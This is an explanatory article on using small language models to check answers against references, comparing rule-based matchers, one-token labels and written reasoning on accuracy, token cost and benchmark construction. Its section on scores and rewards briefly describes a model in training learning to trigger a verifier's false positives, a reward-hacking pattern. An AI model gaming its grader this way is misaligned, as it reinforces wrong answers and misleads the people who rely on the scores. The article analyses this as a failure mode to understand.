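# Small language models as answer verifiers: accuracy and token cost of direct labels and written reasoning

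## What an answer verifier does

An answer verifier is a program or language model that decides whether the final answer in a response matches a reference answer, the answer treated as correct. It takes a question, the reference answer and a candidate response, usually written by another language model, and outputs a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use these verdicts to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) and to reward models during training.

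Checking a response against a reference answer is trivial when the reference is "B" and the response is just the letter B. It is harder when the response is a solution of several thousand words, or when the same quantity can appear as a fraction, a decimal, a formula or a phrase. Ordinary code can handle many of these cases. For the rest, developers often use a second language model, preferably a small one. That model can give its verdict immediately in a single token (a word or piece of a word), or it can write out its reasoning first. Written reasoning may identify an equivalence that an immediate verdict misses, but it requires generating far more text.

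An answer verifier is given the reference answer, so it does not have to solve the question. Some training methods use no reference and take their signal from other sources, such as the majority vote among a model's own answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, treat these as a separate family of rewards. An answer verifier also does not examine the reasoning in a response, so it passes a faulty derivation that reaches the right number. Checking a whole mathematical proof is a stricter task. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counts an error against the verifier if it accepts a proof with even one mistake that experts had marked.

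Rating the quality of open-ended writing is a different task, since there is no single answer to match. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most existing judge models were trained to score qualities such as helpfulness. It argues that using a cut-off to turn such a score into a yes or no is unreliable, because the models weren't trained to make that decision. Some projects need both kinds of judgment and handle them separately. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses code to compare words, letters and numbers with the reference, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model to grade open-ended responses from 1 to 10.

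### Finding the answer and comparing it

Chen and colleagues write the task as a function E of a question q, a response r and a reference answer a. It returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not, and it has two parts:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

The inner function, ε, finds the final answer by collecting every possible answer in the response, scoring each for how well it suits the question, and keeping the one with the highest score. The outer function, ψ, compares that answer with the reference answer.

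The first part can fail even on school arithmetic. In one problem from their data, two people and some dogs are in a pool with 24 legs in the water, and the reference answer is 5 dogs. The response divides 24 by 2 to get "12 people", subtracts the two actual people and gives 10 dogs as the answer. A verifier has to pick out the 10 from the other numbers before it can reject it. Reasoning models write long solutions and often revise them along the way, which leaves many more numbers to choose from.

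People who label such data need rules for awkward cases, and Chen and colleagues give fairly detailed ones. If a response gives one answer and then calculates another, the later one counts. If it keeps switching between answers without settling on one, it is marked incorrect. If the text breaks off during a final check, a clear earlier answer counts. If the letter and the wording of a multiple-choice answer disagree, the wording counts. These conventions are sensible, but another team could reasonably go by the letter instead, and a verifier trained on one team's labels would then score lower on the other's.

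### One answer, three verifiers

Suppose the reference answer to a question is an angle of 0.5π, and the response ends in "90 degrees". The two are equal, since π radians make 180 degrees. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of an equivalence that hand-written rules miss.

A rule-based matcher is ordinary code that extracts an answer and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. A widely used one is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a free library from a company that hosts open AI models. Its documentation describes three steps:

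1. Search patterns pull an answer out of the response. The code tries the most specific answer formats first and prefers matches near the end.
2. The code converts the answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. On the way it tidies the notation and drops units, so that "10 cm" becomes 10.
3. It compares the two expressions, first as text, then as numbers within a set tolerance, and then by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the difference simplifies to zero.

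By these rules, "90 degrees" becomes 90, while 0.5π becomes about 1.571. The difference does not simplify to zero, so the verdict is "incorrect". This is a false negative, meaning that the verifier has rejected a correct response. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a rule-based matcher rejected a model's answer of 45° to a trigonometry question whose reference answer was π/4.

A labelling verifier, which some papers call discriminative, is a language model that reads the same material and outputs only "Correct" or "Incorrect". The xVerify models are of this type. Any conversion from degrees to radians has to happen inside the network as it computes that word, so there is no written working to inspect.

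A reasoning verifier, or generative verifier, writes a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in words) before its verdict. For the 90-degree answer, the useful reasoning would fit on one line: 90 × π/180 = π/2 = 0.5π. Real output is longer. Huang and colleagues print in full what a small reasoning model wrote when comparing 45° with π/4. The model multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and concluded that the answers matched. It then began a second, numbered explanation, which converted π/4 back to 45 degrees and reached the same conclusion. The text is a little under 200 words long and ends with a one-digit verdict.

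### Where fixed rules fail

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists the mistakes of an older matcher that scored a public ranking of open models. The matcher made errors in extracting, converting and comparing answers. It looked for the phrase "Final answer is", so it found nothing when a model put its answer in a box instead. It could not convert intervals, matrices or "100%". Even when it extracted and converted an answer, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and likewise "k = 1" and "1".

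Even smaller differences can make a matcher reject a correct answer. *TinyV* (2025) sorts another matcher's false negatives into types. In one, the reference had a space in "2 x" and the response did not, and in another the reference had +∞ and the response had ∞. Math-Verify fixed many faults of this kind, though the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Other equivalences are hard to cover by adding rules. Huang and colleagues cite a counting problem where the reference was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

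Most of these errors are correct answers marked wrong. When a rule-based matcher accepts an answer, the answer is almost always right, but such matchers rejected about 14% of correct responses in tests by Huang and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe an exception, a matcher that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because its tolerance grew with the size of the number.

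### When the question decides

In the formula above, ψ compares two answers without the question. This is often enough, but some pairs can't be judged without knowing what the question asks for. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + π and 1 + 3.14, where the second answer is wrong in an exact computation but can be accepted in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π.

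Tasks that ask for a particular form raise the opposite problem. Suppose the task is "simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1)" and the reference is x + 1. A response that copies the original fraction hasn't simplified anything, but a purely algebraic comparison would accept it because the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. Hugging Face encountered a similar problem with inequalities. If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the response is "1 < x < 2", Math-Verify returns false by default, although it accepts the pair when the inequality is the reference and the interval is the response. This rule is meant to stop a model from getting credit for repeating an inequality that it should have solved. It is a reasonable guess, but the code doesn't use the question, so it will sometimes reject a solution that was properly worked out and written as an inequality.

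The 90-degree example has the same weakness. The answer is right if the question asks only for an angle, but a strict marker might reject it if the question specifies radians.

Language models are appealing as verifiers in large part because they can read the question along with the two answers, but showing them the question is optional. Huang and colleagues left it out when they tested models that had not been trained as verifiers, to discourage overthinking, and included it for models that had.

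### Prompts in current use

Projects differ in how much they ask the verifier to write. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for one word. They train models to state how confident they are, using exact text matching and Math-Verify for the reward. To evaluate the trained models on five of the question sets, including general-knowledge and medical ones, they use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the verifier. Their prompt gives it the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, and tells it to respond with only "YES" or "NO". They withhold the reasoning behind the predicted answer to avoid biasing the verifier.

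Zhao and colleagues also ask for a bare label. Their system uses code to decide the cases that code can handle safely and sends the rest to GPT-5.4-Mini, a commercial model, which outputs CORRECT or INCORRECT.

In their longer prompt, Huang and colleagues instruct the model to review the question and the reference, compare the two answers, explain step by step whether they mean the same thing, and only then give its decision as a 1 or a 0 in a box. They used almost the same wording with GPT-4o, a much larger model, to produce the labels against which they tested everything else. On 1,000 examples, those labels agreed closely with the judgments of two human annotators.

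### Counting errors

A verifier can reject a correct response, which is a false negative, or accept an incorrect one, which is a false positive. The table shows invented results for a verifier that judged 1,000 responses.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 540 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 600 |
| Response is incorrect | 20 (false positives) | 380 (true negatives) | 400 |

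Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (540 + 380) / 1,000, or 92%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that really are correct, 540 / 560, or 96.4%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, 540 / 600, or 90%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 93.1% here. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier with very poor recall scores poorly even if its precision is perfect.

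A verifier can have high accuracy but a much lower F1. On the mathematics questions in one test set from Chen and colleagues, Math-Verify had an accuracy of 87.7% and an F1 of 64.2%. Such a gap can arise when most of the responses are incorrect, because correctly rejecting them raises accuracy, but F1 does not count true negatives. Even a verifier that rejects nearly everything can then have high accuracy, so an accuracy figure means little without the proportion of correct responses in the test.

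### Scores and rewards

On a benchmark, the verifier's errors distort the score of the model under test. If the 1,000 responses in the table all came from one model, its true score would be 60%, but the verifier accepts only 560 of them, so the measured score would be 56%. False negatives lower the score and false positives raise it, so the two partly cancel. If the errors changed every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

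Matching errors lower some models' scores more than others, because models format their answers differently. When Hugging Face replaced the old matcher on its leaderboard and rescored all 3,751 models, the average rose by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, since they usually put their answers in boxes that the old matcher could not read. The error in the public ranking was serious, but Hugging Face could correct it by running a better matcher.

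Errors in training are harder to undo. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from verdicts on its own answers. It writes a group of responses to each question, the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, made the approach popular. It used an algorithm called GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi set out as follows (leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

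advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four responses and only the first is correct. The rewards should be 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives the correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If the verifier rejects the correct response, perhaps because it said 90 degrees, all four rewards are 0. The advantages are then also 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the verifier accepts the correct response and one of the wrong ones, both get an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the wrong response as strongly as the correct one.

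A false negative mostly wastes a training example, while a false positive reinforces a wrong answer. The harm from false positives depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at random, there is no pattern to learn. If it accepts anything written in a certain style, the model is rewarded for that style and uses it more often, which earns it still more rewards. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas false positives that the model can learn to trigger can stall training or make it collapse, in some cases even when they were rare at the start.

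Training also requires many verdicts. Huang and colleagues used 1,024 questions with eight responses each at every training step, which required 8,192 verdicts. One of their runs lasted 700 steps and so required more than five million verdicts.

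## Why written reasoning could help, and how to calculate its cost

If a verifier wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for each of those five million verdicts, it would generate at least 2.5 billion tokens in a single training run. The argument for writing the reasoning anyway starts with how a language model produces a token.

### One forward pass per token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers (28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba). To produce each token, it passes the preceding text through the stack once, which is called a forward pass. Each layer can use results only from earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another within a pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input doesn't raise this limit, because it makes the computation wider but not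 deeper.

A labelling verifier has one forward pass in which to find the final answer in the response, do any conversion and compare the result with the reference. A reasoning verifier can write out the conversion first, for example "90 × π/180 = π/2" to convert 90° to radians. Later passes take that line as input, so they can use π/2 without working it out again. Writing T tokens takes T passes in sequence, so a longer text allows a calculation with more sequential steps.

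Theorists study what a forward pass can compute by modeling it as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth is constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

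Some ordinary mathematics probably lies outside that class. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies two tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations. It proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer all such problems directly once they are long enough, unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the related class NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe. But a transformer with only five layers can solve both tasks if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues also trained models on these tasks and two others. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while models that wrote out their steps learned to solve the problems.

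Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved more generally that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In their experiments, shallow models could learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) without written steps, because the work can run in parallel. Three other tasks, including applying a series of permutations, seem to require serial work. On those tasks, models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

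The amount of written reasoning matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that transformers gain little from a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length, but gain a clear new ability when the number is proportional to the input length itself. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) tightens the first result by showing that transformers with logarithmically many steps stay inside TC⁰. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, proved in a simplified model of a transformer that deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the string's length.

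### What the proofs leave open

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, not how a particular trained verifier behaves on the few thousand tokens it reads. One well-known theorem guarantees that a transformer will fail at a certain serial task once the prompt is long enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) shows that, for Qwen-2.5-7B, this guarantee begins at a prompt of about 10 to the power of 10^34 tokens. No such prompt could exist, so the theorem does not rule out anything this model might do in practice.

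A proof that a task can't be solved in one pass on every input doesn't rule out solving it in one pass on nearly all of them, as He and colleagues point out. The exceptions may not matter for a verifier with 90% accuracy. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Direct tests at realistic lengths support the general idea that written reasoning can help. Kurtulush ran three open models, of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points, although the models may have seen some of those questions in training. On writing short programs,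 the largest model gained 23.2 points, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost 28.7.

These models were solving problems, whereas an answer verifier already has the reference answer. The large gains on mathematics therefore shouldn't carry over to verification as a whole. They are more relevant to the work that remains once the reference is known, which varies a lot from item to item.

### Which items need serial steps

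A second line of theory, from *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), helps to sort the items. It starts from a limit on how much information can travel from the earlier tokens to the last one, where the model forms its output. The paper calls a problem easy if a fixed amount of information transfer is enough for inputs of any length. Looking up the item at a given position and testing whether two strings are identical are both easy in this sense. Finding an item that is in one list and missing from another is hard when there are many possible items. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did well on the easy problems and failed on fairly small instances of the hard ones.

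The two theories don't always agree. A circuit can decide whether ones outnumber zeros with a single majority gate, but the task is hard by Schnabel and colleagues' measure, and the models they tested did struggle with it. So neither theory is a reliable guide alone. The table applies both theories loosely to four kinds of verification item.

| Item | Example | Work needed | Likely benefit of written steps |
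|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a letter | Reference "B", response ends "so the answer is (B)" | Look up one token and compare it | Very small |
| Converting a unit | 0.5π and 90 degrees | One multiplication, or a remembered fact | Small for common values, larger for unusual ones |
| Expanding a formula | C(n, 4) and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | Several dependent steps of algebra | Large |
| Comparing a long sequence | Two lists of 40 numbers | Many comparisons | Small if the order is fixed, large if it is free |

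Unit conversion sometimes requires calculation and sometimes only recall. "90 degrees = π/2 radians" probably appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model can recall it in one forward pass. The data is unlikely to have included the fact that 37 degrees is about 0.646 radians, so the model has to calculate it.

Formulas are the clearest case for written reasoning, because each step of the algebra depends on the last. The theorems of Feng and colleagues cover this kind of algebra, but they apply to long expressions, and reference answers are usually short. In the scientific test set from *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the average reference answer is 25 tokens long. A model with a few dozen layers may well handle many expressions of that size in one pass, but only experiments can show how many.

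When a verifier compares two lists, order is a bigger problem than length. If the items must be in the same order, the verifier can check every position for a difference in parallel. If any order is allowed, as with the set of solutions to an equation, it has to match each item with one that could be anywhere in the other list. Writing out both lists in sorted order would reduce this to the easier position-by-position check.

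All four kinds of item also require the verifier to find the final answer in the response. One pass may often be enough for this, even when the response is thousands of tokens long. A proof by He and colleagues shows that once a model has finished its own chain of thought, all the serial work is done, and a single pass can read the answer from the text. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not hurt their models' performance. A candidate response is a similar kind of text, so a clearly stated answer should be easy to pick out. Finding the answer would be harder in a response that keeps changing it, because the verifier has to work out which version is final.

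### How reasoning can spoil a verdict

More text also means more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose a verifier writes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all 20 right only 82% of the time. The chance of a wrong verdict is smaller than the remaining 18%, since a model can catch its own mistakes and some mistakes don't affect the verdict. But on an item that needs no calculation, writing out the steps adds risk without any benefit.

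Studies of problem solving find that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports this pattern from several sources. It also says that reasoning models tend to write far too much on simple problems, sometimes hundreds of times as much as an ordinary model for a marginal gain. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) compares several attempts by one model at the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest attempt instead of a random one raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model that is failing to solve a problem will often keep writing. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), however, suggests that long reasoning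 directly causes errors by adding unnecessary steps and letting mistakes compound.

The best length also seems to depend on the model. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that it gets shorter as models become larger and more capable. If so, a small verifier needs to write more text than a large one for the same item, which offsets part of the saving from using a small model.

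A further risk in verification is that a model that starts to reason may solve the question itself, reach a different answer from the reference, and reject a response that matches the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. In one example, the question was about the best goalkeeper, and the new reference was the name of a man who had never played football. A verifier that follows its instructions should accept a response that gives the new name, but many models rejected it. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points when random answers replaced the references.

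Asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought widened that drop to 66.2 points. It narrowed the drop from 27.1 points to 15.7 on general-knowledge questions from another set, and it helped on all four sets when the false references were plausible. Lee and colleagues conclude that written reasoning strengthens the model's reliance on its own beliefs when the conflict is extreme. Training may matter more than prompting. On the science questions with random references, the version of Qwen3-30B that always reasons before answering was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version. These tests exaggerate how often the problem occurs, because most references in a good dataset are correct, but it will occur wherever a reference is wrong or out of date.

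### The price of a verdict

Companies that host models usually charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the total cost of a set of verdicts as:

cost = number of items × (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens)

Input can make up most of a verifier's cost, because the verifier has to read the question, the reference and the whole response. The average response in Zheng and colleagues' test set is 2,980 tokens long. If the input is a round 3,000 tokens and an output token costs four times as much as an input token, a one-token verdict costs 3,000 + 4 × 1 = 3,004, in units of one input token. A verdict with 500 tokens of output costs 3,000 + 4 × 500 = 5,000, which is only 1.66 times as much.

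The price ratio of four is an assumption that affects the result. The next table gives the cost relative to a one-token verdict at three price ratios, all with 3,000 input tokens.

| Output tokens | Output price 2× input | Output price 4× input | Output price 8× input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| 500 | 1.33 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| 1,500 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.99 |

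At a ratio of four, about 750 tokens of reasoning double the cost. Estimates of the cost difference can be much larger if they leave out the input. Laddha and colleagues leave it out when they estimate a nearly 800-fold saving from short verdicts, and they also count the maximum permitted output instead of the measured length.

### Why time behaves differently

Price per token doesn't show that a verifier processes input tokens faster than it generates output tokens. The hardware can process all the input tokens together in one pass because they are available from the start. The verifier has to generate output tokens one at a time, since each pass needs the token from the previous pass.

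Suppose a server takes 0.1 seconds to read 3,000 input tokens and produce the first output token, then 0.01 seconds for each further token. These speeds are invented but plausible for a small model on a modern graphics processor. A one-token label then takes 0.1 seconds, a 500-token verdict about 5.1 seconds, and a 1,500-token verdict about 15.1 seconds. At the assumed prices, the longest verdict costs three times as much as the label, but it takes about 150 times as long.

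Batching recovers much of this for large jobs. The processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each output pass, but it can use them for many items at once. A server working on 100 verdicts in parallel may therefore take only a little longer than it would for one. But batching doesn't speed up any single verdict, so a training step that needs all 8,192 of its verdicts before it can continue has to wait for the longest chain of reasoning.

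Memory limits the size of the batch. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed. Each item needs its own space in the cache, and that space grows as the verifier writes. Each new token also depends on all the earlier ones, so computation and delay grow faster than the number of reasoning tokens even with a cache, as Tomlinson and colleagues note. With 3,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, the effect is moderate, because the last output token is computed from about 50% more text than the first.

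### Cutting the input

A developer can also reduce the cost of the verifier's input. Transformers of this type process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse its stored results for that part. The instructions are the same for every item, and in reinforcement learning several responses share one question and one reference, so it makes sense to put the instructions first, then the question and reference, and the response last. The saving is modest when the response makes up most of the prompt. If 300 of 3,000 input tokens are shared and the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for them (again an assumption), the input cost falls by 9%.

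Shortening the response saves far more. If code extracts the last paragraph and the verifier reads only 300 tokens in all, a label costs 304 units instead of 3,004. A verdict with written reasoning that uses 500 output tokens then costs 2,300 units, or 7.6 times as much as the label. A developer who can cut the input safely could therefore use written reasoning on every item and still pay less than for labels on the full responses.

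Code that shortens a response may remove the final answer or keep an earlier one that was later corrected. The verifier then cannot recover the final answer by reasoning. A sensible compromise is to send the full response whenever the code cannot find a clearly marked answer.

### Extra cost per additional correct verdict

Total cost says nothing about what the money buys. A more useful figure divides the extra cost by the improvement in accuracy:

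extra cost per additional correct verdict = (cost with reasoning − cost of a label) / (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy of a label)

Costs here are per item, and accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1. The figure is meaningless if reasoning lowers accuracy, because the developer would be paying more for worse verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues report that the labelling verifier xVerify-8B was 75.16% accurate on their test set with one output token, while their own reasoning verifier, SCI-Verifier-8B, was 86.28% accurate with an average of 491. For example, at 3,000 input tokens and a price ratio of four, the label costs 3,004 units and the reasoned verdict 4,964. Dividing the difference of 1,960 by the accuracy gain of 0.1112 gives about 17,600 units per additional correct verdict, roughly the price of six labels. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million input tokens, this is less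 than a fifth of a cent.

The comparison favors reasoning in two ways. First, the verifiers are different models, and SCI-Verifier learned from data collected in the same way as the test set, so some of the 11 points may come from its training rather than the written steps. Second, Zheng and colleagues built the test from items on which other models had disagreed. Easier items have fewer errors to correct, so each correction costs more. If the same 491 tokens improved accuracy by only one point, each additional correct verdict would cost as much as 65 labels.

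## How verifiers are tested, and what a score means

The number of tokens needed per additional correct verdict depends on two accuracy scores, which in turn depend on the test set. Each test item includes a candidate response labeled correct or incorrect. Developers of recent verifiers mostly report scores on the same few test sets, but a score of 88% means something different on each.

### Five test sets

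*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 open sources. It dropped proofs and open-ended questions and sorted the rest into four answer types: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple choice and short text. Twenty-two models then answered 8,000 of the questions, and Llama-3.3-70B provisionally labelled each response. For every question, human annotators checked two responses that Llama had accepted and two that it had rejected. At least two people judged each response, and another settled any disagreement. The final set has 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one incorrect response, for a total of 2,000 items. The benchmark is now fairly easy, since Qwen3-4B, a small general model, scored 92.0%.

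For VerifyBench-Hard, the same team collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models and asked five large models to judge them. They kept the responses on which the judges split three to two, sent 2,000 of these to human annotators, and ended up with 1,000 items. The set has 430 multiple-choice items and 88 expressions, so it includes few of the formula comparisons where written reasoning should help most.

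Two 2025 benchmarks are named VerifyBench, one by Yan's team and one by Xuzhao Li and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues cite both but seem to have swapped the descriptions, since they credit Yan's team with 4,000 expert-level science questions. Anyone quoting a VerifyBench score should check which benchmark it comes from.

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces VerifierBench, which was built from more than 1.3 million responses by 53 models to questions from existing benchmarks. Two rounds of automatic filtering removed most of the responses. Human annotators labelled about 5,000 of the rest, and the final set has 2,817 items. These include 891 multiple-choice items, 468 sequences, 434 numbers and 343 formulas, along with short texts, yes-or-no answers and questions in several parts. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers for which the acceptable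 rounding is unclear. Besides "correct" and "incorrect", they use a third label, "invalid", for 199 items in which the response is cut off, repetitive or a refusal, or in which the question or reference answer is defective. When they score verifiers on only two labels, they count "invalid" as incorrect.

SCI-VerifyBench, the source of the scores in the cost calculation, has 500 items each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering. In each subject, 350 items are real responses and 150 are reference answers rewritten by models. The models were told to write equivalent forms, but some of the examples in their instructions aren't equivalent. One replaces the interval from 0 to 1 with five separate numbers, and another replaces 80 °C with "ice bath". The benchmark therefore relies heavily on its human labels. At least two experts with a degree judged each candidate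 item, and Zheng and colleagues used only the items on which the experts agreed.

The smallest set is Principia VerifyBench, from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026). Its answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The team needed a verifier for a new mathematics benchmark and compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with Math-Verify. They sampled 100 cases that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two annotators judged each case and could answer "I don't know". The team kept the 168 cases on which both gave the same judgment. The items contain extracted answers instead of full responses, so they test how well a verifier compares answers but not how well it finds them in a response.

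The annotators agreed with o3 on 94% of the items. Since the two verifiers disagreed on every item, Math-Verify was right on only the other 10. The annotators judged 93 of the answers not equivalent to the reference, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. Huang and colleagues had found that such matchers almost never accept wrong answers, but had tested them mostly on simpler answers. The result doesn't show how common the mistake is, because Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately sampled for it.

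The benchmarks also label answers by different rules. VerifierBench counts an unsimplified formula as incorrect if the question asks for simplification. The experts for SCI-VerifyBench accepted any answer they could transform into the reference. If the task is to simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1), a response that repeats the expression unchanged would probably be labeled incorrect in VerifierBench and correct in SCI-VerifyBench.

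### Selection by disagreement

In these tests, "hard" usually means that several models disagreed about the item. Disagreement is a quick way to find interesting cases among a million responses, but it isn't quite the same as difficulty. Judges may disagree because the mathematics is subtle, or because the response is ambiguous or oddly formatted. They may also agree and be wrong. If every judge rejects "37 degrees" when the reference is 0.646 radians, the filter treats the item as easy and discards it, so the test set contains none of the mistakes that all the judges share.

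Selection also limits the scores of the five models used as judges. On every item in VerifyBench-Hard, two or three of the five were right, so their average accuracy during selection had to be between 40% and 60%. Their published average is 60.6%, presumably because the models gave slightly different verdicts when Yan and colleagues ran them again. The same five models average 91.1% on VerifyBench.

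Liu and colleagues used both direct labels and written reasoning to filter items for VerifierBench. They first asked three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to label each response without reasoning, and removed the items on which all three agreed. For three mathematics sources, they also counted Math-Verify's verdict. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then judged the remaining items with written reasoning under several prompts. Items on which its verdicts agreed went into the training data pool, and the rest went to human annotators.

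Reasoning verifiers benefit when a test removes the items that small models label consistently, because written steps would have used more tokens on those items with little gain in accuracy. Removing these items also lowers the scores of the three Qwen models. When the three split two to one, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such items can't exceed 67%. Their published averages are between 57% and 64%. Liu and colleagues report that their CompassVerifier-7B beats Qwen2.5-7B by 41.3 points of F1, but part of that gap comes from the way they chose the items.

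Removing the items on which DeepSeek-V3's reasoned verdicts agree has the opposite effect. Some of those items are hard to judge with a direct label but easy to settle with a few written steps, so they are the best cases for reasoning. Verdicts on most of the remaining items are unreliable in both formats. The net bias could favor either format, and it can't be calculated without the discarded items.

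Even when filtering favors neither format, it exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 ordinary items are easy and both formats get all of them right. On the 1,000 hard items, labels are right 60% of the time and reasoned verdicts 80%. A test made only of hard items shows a gap of 20 points, but across all 10,000 items the accuracies are 96% and 98%. Each additional correct verdict therefore takes ten times as many extra tokens across all the items as it does on the filtered test.

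A test set without easy items also can't measure how often reasoning leads the verifier to misjudge them. If the reasoning verifier gets 3% of the easy items wrong, it loses 270 correct verdicts there and gains only 200 on the hard items, so it does worse overall.

### The balance of labels

A program that always answers "incorrect" without using a model provides a useful baseline. The table gives its score for each test set.

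| Test set | Items | Correct responses | Score for always answering "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 1,000 | 291 | 70.9% |
| VerifierBench | 2,817 | 1,092 | 61.2% |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 2,500 | Slightly over half | At most about 47% |
| Principia VerifyBench | 168 | 75 | 55.4% |

The SCI-VerifyBench figure is inferred from a baseline in the AutoVerifier paper by Zhao and colleagues, which reports results on four of these sets. The baseline accepts a response only if its text exactly matches the reference. Full solutions almost never match exactly, so the baseline rejects nearly everything. It scored 50.6% on VerifyBench, 70.8% on VerifyBench-Hard and 61.5% on VerifierBench, close to the share of incorrect responses in each. It scored 46.7% on SCI-VerifyBench, which suggests that a similar share of the responses there are incorrect.

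On VerifyBench-Hard, some models do little or no better than this baseline of always answering "incorrect", which scores 70.9%. In Yan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 70.9%. A verifier with 85% accuracy makes about half as many errors as the baseline, and one with 90% accuracy makes about a third as many.

Yan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to large models' tendency to accept wrong answers, which means that most disputed responses are incorrect. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern and removed some incorrect responses from VerifierBench to reduce the imbalance.

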